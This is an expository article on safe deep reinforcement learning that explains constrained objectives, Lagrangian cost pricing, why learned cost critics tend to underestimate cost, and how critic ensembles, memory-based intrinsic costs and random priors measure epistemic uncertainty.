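# Critic ensembles and cautious cost estimates in deep reinforcement learning

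## Costs, critics and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the actions and predict their consequences. Because some errors do harm, researchers in safe reinforcement learning study agents that must earn reward while keeping a measured harm, called the cost, below a limit. Such an agent has to predict the cost of actions it has hardly tried, and these predictions are the most likely to be wrong. One remedy is a critic ensemble, in which several networks estimate the same cost and the agent treats an action as more costly where their estimates differ.

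### The constrained problem

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing safe agents. In one task, a small robot must drive to a marked goal without entering certain circles on the floor. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

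At each time step the robot is in a state s, which here consists of sensor readings of its speed and of the direction and distance of the goal and the hazards. It picks an action a, a combination of turning and driving. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The simulator then returns a reward r for progress towards the goal and a cost c, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if it is not. A discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives rewards and costs less weight the further they are in the future. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37, and a robot that stayed in a hazard forever would have a total discounted cost of 100.

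Write J_r(π) for the discounted reward that a policy collects on average (its expected return), and J_c(π) for the discounted cost. A constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that most of the field takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, asks for the policy that does the following:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A human picks the cost limit d, and its meaning depends on whether the cost is discounted. Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted total for an episode, and many experiments do the same. A limit of 5 over a thousand steps corresponds to a discounted limit of only about 0.5 if γ is 0.99 and the violations are spread evenly.

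Ray and colleagues give two reasons for setting a limit instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty yields the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the robot is unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that works for the finished policy does not keep the robot within the limit while it is still learning. A limit also fits the way people usually think about safety requirements, since below some point further reductions no longer matter much.

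A weakness of the constraint is that it limits only the average cost. Nineteen episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 100 satisfy a limit of 5 exactly as well as twenty episodes with a cost of 5 each. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the constraint because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal.

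### What a critic learns

The robot can easily observe the cost of the current step, but choosing an action also requires predicting the costs that follow. A cost critic is a network Q_c(s,a) that predicts the total discounted future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A reward critic Q_r(s,a) does the same for reward.

One could train the cost critic by waiting until each episode ends and adding up what happened. Most methods do not wait. After a single step from s to a next state s′, they form a training target

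y = c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

where c is the cost just observed and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. They then adjust the network so that Q_c(s,a) moves a little towards y. If the episode has ended, y is just c. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter on this family of methods, uses the word bootstrapping for it: *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes estimates that learn in part from other estimates.

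For example, suppose that a hazard takes two steps to cross, each with a cost of 1, and that γ = 0.9. The correct prediction for the second step inside the hazard is 1. For the first step inside it is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and for the last step before the hazard it is 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. A critic whose predictions all start at zero first learns about the steps where the robot incurs a cost. The target for approaching the hazard rises only after the prediction for entering it has risen, so the critic learns about the danger one step at a time, working backwards from the hazard.

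Mistakes spread the same way. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.4 for entering the hazard, the target for the approach is 0.36 instead of 1.71. The robot can drive the approach a thousand times without correcting this, because the error is in the critic's prediction for the next step.

### Learning from stored experience

Every real step that a robot takes while learning may do damage, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each one. On-policy methods update the policy with data that the same policy has just collected, and then collect more. Off-policy methods keep old experience and reuse it. Many methods in this field build on Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm. ObjectRL's pseudocode for it alternates between two parts. In the first, the agent acts and stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. In the second, it draws a random batch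 from the buffer, computes a target for each transition and updates the networks. A safe version also needs to store the cost of each transition.

In their robot tasks, Eckel and colleagues gave the off-policy methods replay buffers that held 500,000 transitions and began each run with 50,000 random steps. Such a buffer holds a mixture of transitions from the agent's past policies.

The training target, however, uses the current policy's action a′, which past policies may never have taken in that state. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this mismatch a distributional shift, which grows worse when the agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot collect new data. A network returns a number for any input, but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that ordinary training gives no guarantee about the error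 on inputs unlike those in the data. Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, traced much of the instability of off-policy learning to these untried actions, because errors in their estimates enter the targets and accumulate over successive updates.

Thin coverage is almost unavoidable for the robot. Turning and driving are continuous, so even in a familiar spot it has tried only a few of the possible actions. Random driving at the start rarely takes it far. As the policy gets better at avoiding hazards, it also produces less new data about them, and a fixed-size buffer will usually overwrite the records of old crossings. The critic may then have little recent evidence about the places where its predictions matter for safety.

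### Putting a price on cost

The critics still have to influence the policy. The most common way is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[ Q_r(s,a) − λ (Q_c(s,a) − d) ]

where E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training alternates between two updates.

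Suppose the robot can cut across a hazard or drive around it. The shortcut has a predicted return of 10 and a predicted cost of 8; the detour has a predicted return of 8 and a predicted cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and λ is currently 0.4.

1. *Policy update.* The policy shifts towards the action with the higher value of Q_r − λQ_c. (The term λd is the same for both routes and makes no difference.) The short cut scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 and the detour 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so the robot moves towards the short cut.
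2. *Multiplier update.* The predicted cost of the policy is now about 8, which is 3 above the limit. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.3 to 0.7. If the cost had been below the limit λ would have fallen, though never below zero.

With the new λ, the short cut scores 4.4 and the detour 5.2, so the next policy update favours the detour. The detour's cost of 4 is under the limit, so λ starts to fall again, and three updates later the short cut scores higher. A real policy moves only part of the way at each update, but this oscillation is a known problem, and *CSPO* (2026) starts from the observation that standard Lagrangian updates can overshoot and oscillate. The best policy here mixes the two routes. They score the same at λ = 0.5, and a robot that takes the short cut a quarter of the time has an expected cost of exactly 5, which is the limit.

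The method can enforce a limit, but it lowers reward. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, with its Lagrangian version on 18 Safety Gym environments. The Lagrangian version reduced the average violation of the limit to about 3% of unconstrained PPO's, and the return to 24%.

All of this depends on the cost critic's estimates being roughly accurate. Wu and colleagues contrast it with the reward critic, which can be far off and still useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly. If Q_r were 20 too high for both routes, the robot's choice would not change. But if the cost critic put the short cut at 4.5 instead of 8, λ would fall from 0.4 to 0.35, and the robot would keep crossing the hazard while the penalty for doing so shrank. Off-policy learning tends to underestimate cost in this way, which makes the problem worse than random noise would be.

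### Two kinds of uncertainty

A cost prediction can be uncertain because the agent lacks data or because the world is random. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Someone who flips it to learn the probability of heads starts out with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If the true probability is 0.3, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.05 after 100 flips and by about 0.005 after 10,000. The randomness of each flip is aleatoric uncertainty, which more flips don't reduce.

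The robot can face both kinds of uncertainty. It may come to a type of passage it has never driven through, where a few visits would remove most of the uncertainty. Or it may have a loose wheel that makes it skid into a hazard on one sharp turn in ten. After thousands of such turns, it still cannot predict whether it will skid on the next one, but it can estimate the average cost very accurately.

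More data helps only in the first case. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) argues that, in exploration, a measure that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can send the agent to places that are very uncertain but where it has little left to learn. Our robot, for example, would keep practising sharp turns after it had stopped learning much from them.

The distinction also affects when to add a margin to the cost estimate. The limit d applies to expected cost, which already includes a well-measured chance of skidding. Adding a margin for that chance would make the safety requirement stricter. A designer may well want this, and methods based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, do it explicitly. Lack of data is different because the estimate of expected cost may then be wrong.

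Epistemic uncertainty in a critic also comes, less obviously, from its training targets. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes that one has to consider the uncertainty in the targets as well as whether the network has trained on a state at all. The robot may have driven an approach road many times, but the critic's cost estimate for the road can still be uncertain because it depends on the critic's prediction for the unexplored area behind it.

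### Training cost and test cost

Training cost is what the agent incurs while it collects data, and test cost is what the learned policy incurs in later evaluation. In a simulator, only test cost matters much. Training cost also matters for a robot that learns among people, because a collision during training is as harmful as one afterwards.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both, and measure the first by the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 5 per episode, a cost rate of 0.005 or less means that training episodes stayed within the limit on average. Eckel and colleagues think this measure still leaves out too much. They give an example of two routes with similar total costs, where one stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other never for more than three. They propose also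 measuring the longest unbroken stretch of violations.

On-policy methods collect their data with the same policy that they are improving, so their training and test costs are closely linked. Off-policy methods can collect data with a more exploratory policy, so a method with low test costs may still have high training costs. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained simulated cars to cross an intersection without traffic lights. They compared a version of ORAC, a method that seeks out promising but uncertain actions, with CAL, the cautious method of Wu and colleagues. In 2,000 test runs, ORAC had 18 collisions and CAL had 23. During training, ORAC had 3,589 collisions and off-road events, and CAL had 739. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so the small difference in the tests could easily be luck.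 The difference in training was nearly fivefold, and ORAC also had more of these events during training in the other two traffic scenarios.

### Several critics instead of one

An agent cannot check its cost critic's predictions where it has no data, but it can compare them with those of other critics. CAL trains several cost critics on the same stored experience, with the same architecture but different random initial weights. Where data are plentiful, the critics' predictions tend to be similar. Where data are thin, the initial weights have more influence and the predictions tend to differ more. The agent treats this disagreement, σ, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Instead of the average prediction, it uses an upper bound equal to the average plus k times σ, where k is a caution coefficient that the designer chooses. A route then gets a low cost estimate only if the critics' predictions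 are both low and fairly close together.

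## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

A cost critic's predictions can be right on average for every action and still be too low for the action that the policy picks. Suppose a robot can choose between ten actions that each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A policy that minimizes predicted cost picks the action with the lowest prediction, which is about 6.9 on average, but the robot still incurs a cost of 10.

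In general, if the errors average zero, then

E[ min over a of Q̂_c(s,a) ] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s,a)

where Q̂_c is the critic's prediction and Q_c is the true expected cost. The argument goes back to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, who made it for reward. There the agent picks the highest prediction, so the bias is upwards. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they calculated an average bias of ε(n−1)/(n+1). With ten actions and the same standard deviation of 2, this comes to 2.8, close to the 3.1 for normal errors.

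The bias is larger when there are more actions and when they are closer in true cost. In the example, it is 1.1 with two actions and 5.0 with a hundred. *Maxmin Q-learning* notes that this is because one estimate is more likely to be extreme by chance when there are more actions. If one action is so much better than the others that the ranges of error don't overlap, the agent picks it regardless of the errors and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation to be close to the worst case, since many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and games to be less affected, since few moves are good.

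The example assumes that the errors are independent, but a network's errors for similar actions are usually correlated. An error that all ten actions share doesn't affect which one has the lowest estimate. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected minimum rises from 6.9 to about 8.5.

Under the Lagrangian method, the policy favours actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, so the cost critic's errors affect its choice only when λ is above zero. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The predicted cost of the chosen action is then about 8.6 on average when λ is 0.5, and 7.8 when λ is 1. The estimate therefore gets worse as λ rises and the policy puts more weight on reducing cost.

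Finally, a robot with continuous actions can't compare all of them, so it changes its policy a little at a time, using the critic to choose the direction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier argument about reward to this case. It compares two small updates from the same policy, one guided by the true cost and one by the critic. The critic-guided update produces a policy with a predicted cost no higher than the other's and a true cost no lower. If the critic's estimate is not too high on average for the policy guided by the true cost, it can't be too high on average for the critic-guided one. The condition matters because a critic that starts out far too high can stay too high for a while.

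### How the error spreads

An error in the prediction for the next state passes to the state before through the training target. Since the policy picks the next action a′ partly for its low predicted cost, the errors that pass back tend to be in the same direction. Let b be the error that this selection adds at each step, and B the error that builds up in the predictions for earlier states. The target includes both, discounted once:

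B = γ(b + B), and so B = γb / (1 − γ)

With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the prediction one step back is too low by 0.9. The one before it is too low by 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and the next by 2.44, and the error approaches 9 as the chain gets longer. With γ = 0.99, which Wu et al. and Gao et al. both use, the limit is 99 times b.

This is close to a worst case. It assumes that selection adds the same error at every step, that the steps go on indefinitely, and that no new data corrects the predictions. If only ten steps remain in the episode, the total at γ = 0.99 is about 9.5b instead of 99b. Where one action is clearly best, b is close to zero. Real costs are never negative, so an estimate can be too low by more than the true cost only if the network outputs a negative number.

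Errors can still accumulate and become large in practice. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving. One of their less successful networks often learned values that were 10 or more above the correct ones, although no correct value could be higher than 1.

Overestimates spread less. If the critic puts the cost of an action too high, the policy tends to avoid that action, so it seldom appears as a′ in a target. The policy favors actions whose cost is underestimated. The robot may eventually correct an underestimate by taking the action and recording what happens, but by then it has incurred the cost. Off-policy learning makes the problem worse because the critic's errors are larger for actions that are rare in the replay buffer.

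### Why a small error matters more for cost

Reward critics have a similar bias, but they only have to rank the actions correctly, while the cost estimate also has to be on the same side of the limit as the true cost. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the Lagrangian objective, in which the best λ for a given policy is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero if it is below.

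In practice λ moves in small steps, but the direction of each step still depends on whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the policy's true cost is 5.1 and the critic's estimate is 4.9. The error is only 4%, yet λ falls when it should rise. If the true cost were 2, an error of 0.2 would do no harm, because λ would fall either way. But the policy's cost is usually near the limit, since the policy can often earn more reward by using up the cost it is allowed.

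A persistent bias also changes where training settles. As long as the limit restricts the policy, λ stops moving when the *estimated* cost equals d. If the estimate is too low by u, the true cost is then d + u. The robot's limit of 5 violations per episode is about 0.5 after discounting at γ = 0.99, so an estimate that is too low by 0.5 would allow about ten violations per episode. By the formula above, an error of 0.005 added at each step could produce this bias.

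A designer can avoid part of this by updating λ from the costs of recent episodes instead of from the critic. This is easiest in on-policy learning, where those episodes come from the current policy. However, the policy update still relies on the critic and so favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

### Measuring the bias

In a simulator, researchers can measure the bias directly by freezing the current policy, running it for many episodes and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this at successive points in training, using 100 episodes each time, for SAC-Lag (Soft Actor-Critic with a Lagrange multiplier and no margin for uncertainty). On two example tasks, they found what they call severe underestimation, along with poor compliance with the cost limit. They published the results as curves and did not report the average size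 of the bias.

More training on the same data did not solve the problem for the off-policy methods compared with CAL. In tests on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 network updates per environment step, more updates raised the reward of these methods but did not bring them closer to respecting the cost limit.

The bias also occurs in methods that learn from fresh data. Gao and colleagues tested two of these, CPO, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts λ with a feedback controller. Compared with the true cost averaged over 1,000 episodes, the critics' estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Neither experiment shows how much larger the bias is in off-policy learning, but in 2026 Li and colleagues still named cost underestimation as one of the main reasons off-policy methods break their limits.

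This kind of measurement depends on the test episodes including enough costly events. If a serious accident happens in one episode in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 test episodes include none. The measured cost is then also too low, so a critic that underestimates cost can look accurate.

### Taking the higher of two estimates

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a simple correction. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm that trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target. For cost, one would use the higher prediction. In the example with ten actions, adding a second critic whose errors are independent of the first's raises the expected minimum from 6.9 to about 8.7. This is still below 10 because the policy now picks an action for which both critics' predictions happen to be low.

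The TD3 paper notes that its two critics are not entirely independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and their targets depend on each other. Gao and colleagues tested the two-critic method on cost estimates in two navigation tasks and found that it reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

### MICE: remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues instead propose Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which keeps a record of states in which the agent has incurred a cost. MICE adds an extra cost, called the intrinsic cost, to states that resemble the recorded ones. The cost that comes from the environment is called the extrinsic cost. The method doesn't use disagreement between critics.

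1. *Storing.* After each round of data collection, the algorithm stores the states in which the cost was above zero. It first multiplies each state's sensor readings by a fixed random matrix, which gives a shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves the distances between states.
2. *Comparing.* For each state in the training data, the algorithm finds the ten nearest states in the memory. Each contributes a similarity of ξ/(l² + ξ), where l is the distance and ξ is 0.001. The intrinsic cost c^I is the square root of the sum of these similarities, which the algorithm then normalises.
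3. *Adding.* The training target becomes c + βc^I + γ · Q_c(s′, a′). The weight β rises when the critic is too low and falls when it is too high.

The similarity drops quickly with distance. Before normalisation, a state that coincides with all ten neighbours has an intrinsic cost of about 3.2. This falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from all of them, and to 0.1 at a distance of 1. The cost estimate therefore rises before a robot enters a known hazard, while the estimate for open floor hardly changes.

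To adjust β, the algorithm checks whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. It compares the estimate with the discounted cost of episodes the current policy has just produced, which serves as a stand-in for the true value. MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, so that the new policy visits roughly the same states as the one that filled the memory.

Gao and colleagues prove two results about MICE. The first is an upper bound on the cost after an update:

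J_c(new policy) ≤ d − I + √(2φ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here, I is the total discounted intrinsic cost, φ is the maximum size of the update, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one. The bound is lower than CPO's by I. But with the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is very small. The proof also uses the true cost values, which a critic whose estimates are too low doesn't provide.

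The second result is that the cost estimates converge to the correct values. It requires a finite number of states, a table in place of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, including the unsafe ones. The extra cost must also fade to zero, so the formula for β contains a factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% after 500 updates. The memory then has little influence on the estimates, even if the original bias remains.

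The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They set the cost limit to 25 and trained each method for ten million steps per run, using six random seeds. They compared MICE with several on-policy methods, including PID Lagrangian and two methods designed for zero violations. MICE exceeded the cost limit less often than most of them and earned similar or higher reward. They report that it had no violations at any point in training on the running tasks. As with SAC-Lag, the results are mostly curves, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine.

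MICE's estimation bias also approached zero in the experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm adjusts β using measured costs, and the test compares the critic with measured costs too. A separate experiment supports the idea of a memory more directly. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising every estimate by the same amount evidently doesn't have the same effect as raising the estimates near known hazards.

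Unlike a critic ensemble, MICE needs a distance between states that reflects danger, so that similar sensor readings mean similar risk. It also needs fresh episodes to set β, which on-policy learning provides. And it has to compare every training state with the whole memory, so its running time grows with the number of training states multiplied by the size of the memory. Li and colleagues think the idea could in principle extend to off-policy methods, but the original implementation is on-policy.

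The algorithm also needs to know which states are unsafe. In the experiments, the simulator identifies them without error. For noisy costs, Gao and colleagues suggest storing a state when its expected future cost is above a threshold. If a critic estimates that cost, the same underestimation may affect which states are stored.

Most importantly, the memory is empty until someone has incurred a cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is too expensive in areas such as autonomous driving, and suggest filling the memory from existing data. Even then, the memory adds nothing to the estimate for a hazard unlike any it contains. Several critics trained on the same data may at least make different predictions for such a hazard.

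## How disagreement between critics measures missing knowledge

Critics diverge away from their data, and fitting straight lines to a few points shows why. Suppose several models must predict the cost of driving at x = 5 in a corridor where a robot has measured it only at x = 0 and x = 1. Each model fits a line to its own pair of noisy measurements, y₀ and y₁. The line's value at x is (1 − x)y₀ + x·y₁, which is 5y₁ − 4y₀ at x = 5. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the measured points and about 0.07 halfway between them. At x = 5 it is about 0.64, because the effect of a small difference in slope grows with distance.

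These lines differ only because their measurements y₀ and y₁ differ, since two points determine a line. A neural network is more flexible than a line, so several networks can fit the same points and still differ elsewhere. Even quadratic curves a + bx + cx² can do this, because adding any multiple of x − x² doesn't change the curve's values at x = 0 and x = 1. The two points therefore leave one degree of freedom.

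Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an exact result for linear models with more weights than data points. Gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that the data determine, and the rest keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, then

σ(x) = α · ‖P x‖

where P x is the part of the input x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. For the curve, this comes to α·|x − x²|/√2. With α = 0.1, the disagreement is zero at the two measured points, 0.018 halfway between them and 1.4 at x = 5.

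Something similar happens with critics, although the mathematics of deep networks is less tidy:

1. The critics start with different random weights, so their predictions differ everywhere.
2. Training pulls every critic's prediction for a visited state and action towards a target. If the targets are similar, the predictions become similar too.
3. The same updates also change the predictions for inputs that resemble the visited ones, so the critics come to agree there as well.
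4. For actions unlike any in the replay buffer, the updates leave much of the original difference in place, or even enlarge it.

The agent then computes σ(s,a), the standard deviation of the E predictions for one state and action.

The lines also show how disagreement can fail to measure missing knowledge. If a hazard begins at x = 4, every line misses it. If the robot measures the cost at x = 0 and x = 1 a hundred times as often, the disagreement at x = 5 falls from 0.64 to 0.064, although the robot has learned nothing about the hazard. The models disagree only about the slope, but the error comes from assuming that the cost follows a straight line. Critics with the same architecture can also share an error, and then σ is small where the error is large.

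### Making the critics differ

*Bootstrap masks.* The bootstrap is a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by fitting a model repeatedly to random resamples of the data. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, adapted it to an agent that learns video games. Their network has shared lower layers and ten separate output branches, called heads, each of which works as a critic. For every episode, the algorithm draws a flag w_k for each head k, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and stores it in the replay buffer with the data. Head k then trains only on data with w_k = 1, so its loss for a transition is

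w_k · (Q_k(s,a) − y_k)²

where y_k is a target from the head's own earlier predictions.

In tests on the game Breakout, the value of p made little difference, so Osband and colleagues chose p = 1, which gives every head all the data and saves training time. The heads still differed enough to be useful because they had different initial weights. Osband and colleagues suggest that separate targets helped, since small initial differences can grow when each head learns from its own predictions. They also warn that random initial weights will not be enough in every setting.

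Masks have a disadvantage for cost critics. Suppose the robot has had only one serious accident. With ten critics and p = 0.5, about five never train on that episode. The critics then disagree more about the accident, but their average predicted cost is also lower.

*Random prior functions.* *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds to each critic a second random network that never trains:

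Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + g_k(s,a)

Here f_k is the trainable part and g_k is the fixed part, called the prior function. Suppose the target for a visited action is 2, and two critics have prior functions that return 1 and −1 there. The trainable parts learn to output 1 and 3, so both critics predict 2. For an unvisited action, the prior functions may return 4 and −2. If the trainable parts still output 1 and 3, the critics predict 5 and 1. They disagree because the trainable parts were trained to cancel the difference between the prior functions only on the data.

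The paper left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested this on a small curve-fitting task in which the data lay in separate clusters. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks lost its disagreement in the gaps between clusters, and so did ten networks with standard random networks as priors. Those priors were almost straight lines over the whole range, so fitting them at the clusters nearly fixed them in between. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced them with sums of random waves:

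g(x) = √(2/m) · Σ cos(ω_i · x + b_i)

where m is the number of waves, and the frequencies ω_i and shifts b_i are random. The designer chooses a length scale that determines how quickly the waves vary. With these priors, the disagreement grew with distance from the data, including in the gaps. A robot needs this too, since the unfamiliar action may lie between two familiar ones.

Random priors cause a problem of their own when a critic learns from its own predictions. If one writes f + g into the training target and rearranges, the trainable part learns as if the cost of the step were

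c + γ · g(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

If g is −1 at the next state and 2 at the current one, and γ is 0.9, this adds −2.9 to a true cost of 0 or 1. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such noise makes the value estimates less accurate, so they split the critic into parts. One network learns the mean value from real rewards, another learns to cancel g on visited data, and a third carries the uncancelled remainder back through time.

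*Diversity penalties.* Even when critics have different weights, they can respond in the same way to a small change of action. If they agree on an action in the data, and their predictions also rise or fall at the same rate in every direction, they will agree on nearby actions that nobody has tried. EDAC, a method from 2021, therefore penalises critics whose gradients point the same way. The gradient ∇_a Q_i is the direction in which a change of action raises the prediction of critic i fastest. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss as the average prediction error of the critics plus

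η · Σ over pairs i < j of (∇_a Q_i · ∇_a Q_j) / (‖∇_a Q_i‖ · ‖∇_a Q_j‖)

averaged over the data. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight η sets how strongly the critics have to differ. EDAC can manage with fewer critics as a result, but part of the disagreement now comes from η and would be there whatever the data showed.

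*Different output formats.* Some critics predict the whole distribution of future reward or cost instead of its average. A network cannot represent every possible distribution, so it uses a simplified form, such as the probabilities of fixed cost levels or the costs at fixed quantiles. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines models with different forms. Applied to cost, if Π_k is the operation that converts a distribution into the form of model k, the model learns from a target of the type

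Π_k(c + γ · Z(s′,a′))

where Z is the predicted distribution of future cost. The models lose different information in the conversion, so they make different errors when data are scarce. The paper reports that its algorithm, PE-DQN, improved exploration, but it did not test the idea on cost limits.

### The Bayesian reading and its limits

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible cost functions, and updates it with data to obtain the posterior. Epistemic uncertainty is high where the functions that remain plausible disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets bootstrapped critics as an approximation to this posterior, with each critic as one plausible function. Osband and colleagues used the same idea for exploration. Their agent picks one head at random at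 the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends, as if it were a sample from the posterior.

This interpretation depends on the designer's choices. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, point out that the distribution of critics depends on the network architecture and the training algorithm as well as on the data and the policy. Choosing an architecture and a training algorithm amounts to imposing a belief about which functions are plausible.

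By Young's result for linear models, the ensemble's standard deviation σ is α·‖P x‖. The posterior standard deviation is τ·‖P x‖, where τ is the standard deviation of the weights under the correct prior. If the starting weights are half as large as they should be, σ is also half as large as it should be everywhere. In a simulation with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 ensemble members, the ensemble's variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, but it equalled the true posterior variance only where α equalled τ. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) likewise lists the variance of the initial weights among the important settings of its algorithm.

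In this linear case, σ at least ranks inputs correctly, and a designer could fix its scale by multiplying it by one factor, but the right factor varies. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of σ depends on the task, and uses conformal calibration, a method that adjusts uncertainty estimates to observed errors. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) describes some earlier work on automated driving that divided σ by the mean prediction instead. This would be awkward for cost, because a nearly safe action with a mean of 0.01 and a σ of 0.05 would get a ratio of 5, while a dangerous one with a mean of 10 and a σ of 3 would get a ratio of only 0.3.

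Young also constructed a case in which networks stop disagreeing even though the uncertainty remains. Each task has a hidden bit, and the network trains on inputs whose labels are coin flips that reveal nothing about it. The network then has to predict the label of a different input, and that label matches the bit 90% of the time. By a standard measure of information, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 however many coin flips the network sees. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they all learned to predict fifty-fifty.

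That experiment concerns networks that train across many tasks and have a single best answer to converge on. Critics that share one replay buffer are closer to the linear case, so the collapse need not happen to them. The example still shows that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty only when they cover what is still unknown. A robot that keeps crossing an open floor learns nothing about what is behind a closed door, though a single look might be enough to find out. In safe learning, however, the robot may have to avoid collecting the informative data.

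Random costs can also affect σ. An ordinary critic predicts only an average, so with plenty of data the critics agree even if outcomes vary widely. With few data, the noise affects each critic's fit differently, and Chenreddy and Delage say that ensembles often mix the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble of critics that predict distributions can separate them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the total variance into two parts:

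epistemic = average over quantiles of the variance between critics

aleatoric = variance, over quantiles, of the critics' average prediction

For example, suppose one critic predicts a future cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another predicts 2 or 12 with equal probability. At each quantile, both critics are 1 away from their average, so the epistemic variance is 1. The averages at the two quantiles are 1 and 11, and their variance is 25. Most of the uncertainty is therefore randomness that both critics predict.

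### Independent and shared training targets

So far we have treated the targets as given, but a critic's target includes a prediction for the next state. It matters a great deal whether each critic uses its own prediction or all the critics share one.

Suppose the robot has just incurred a cost of 1, γ is 0.9, and two critics predict 7 and 13 for the next state (10 ± 3). With independent targets, the critics learn towards 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 and 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7 (10 ± 2.7), so almost all of the disagreement moves back one step. With a shared target, none of it does, because both critics learn towards the same number. That number is 10 if the algorithm averages their predictions, or 12.7 if it takes the higher one. Taking the higher prediction still makes the estimate for the earlier state more cautious, but σ at that state no longer shows that the future is uncertain.

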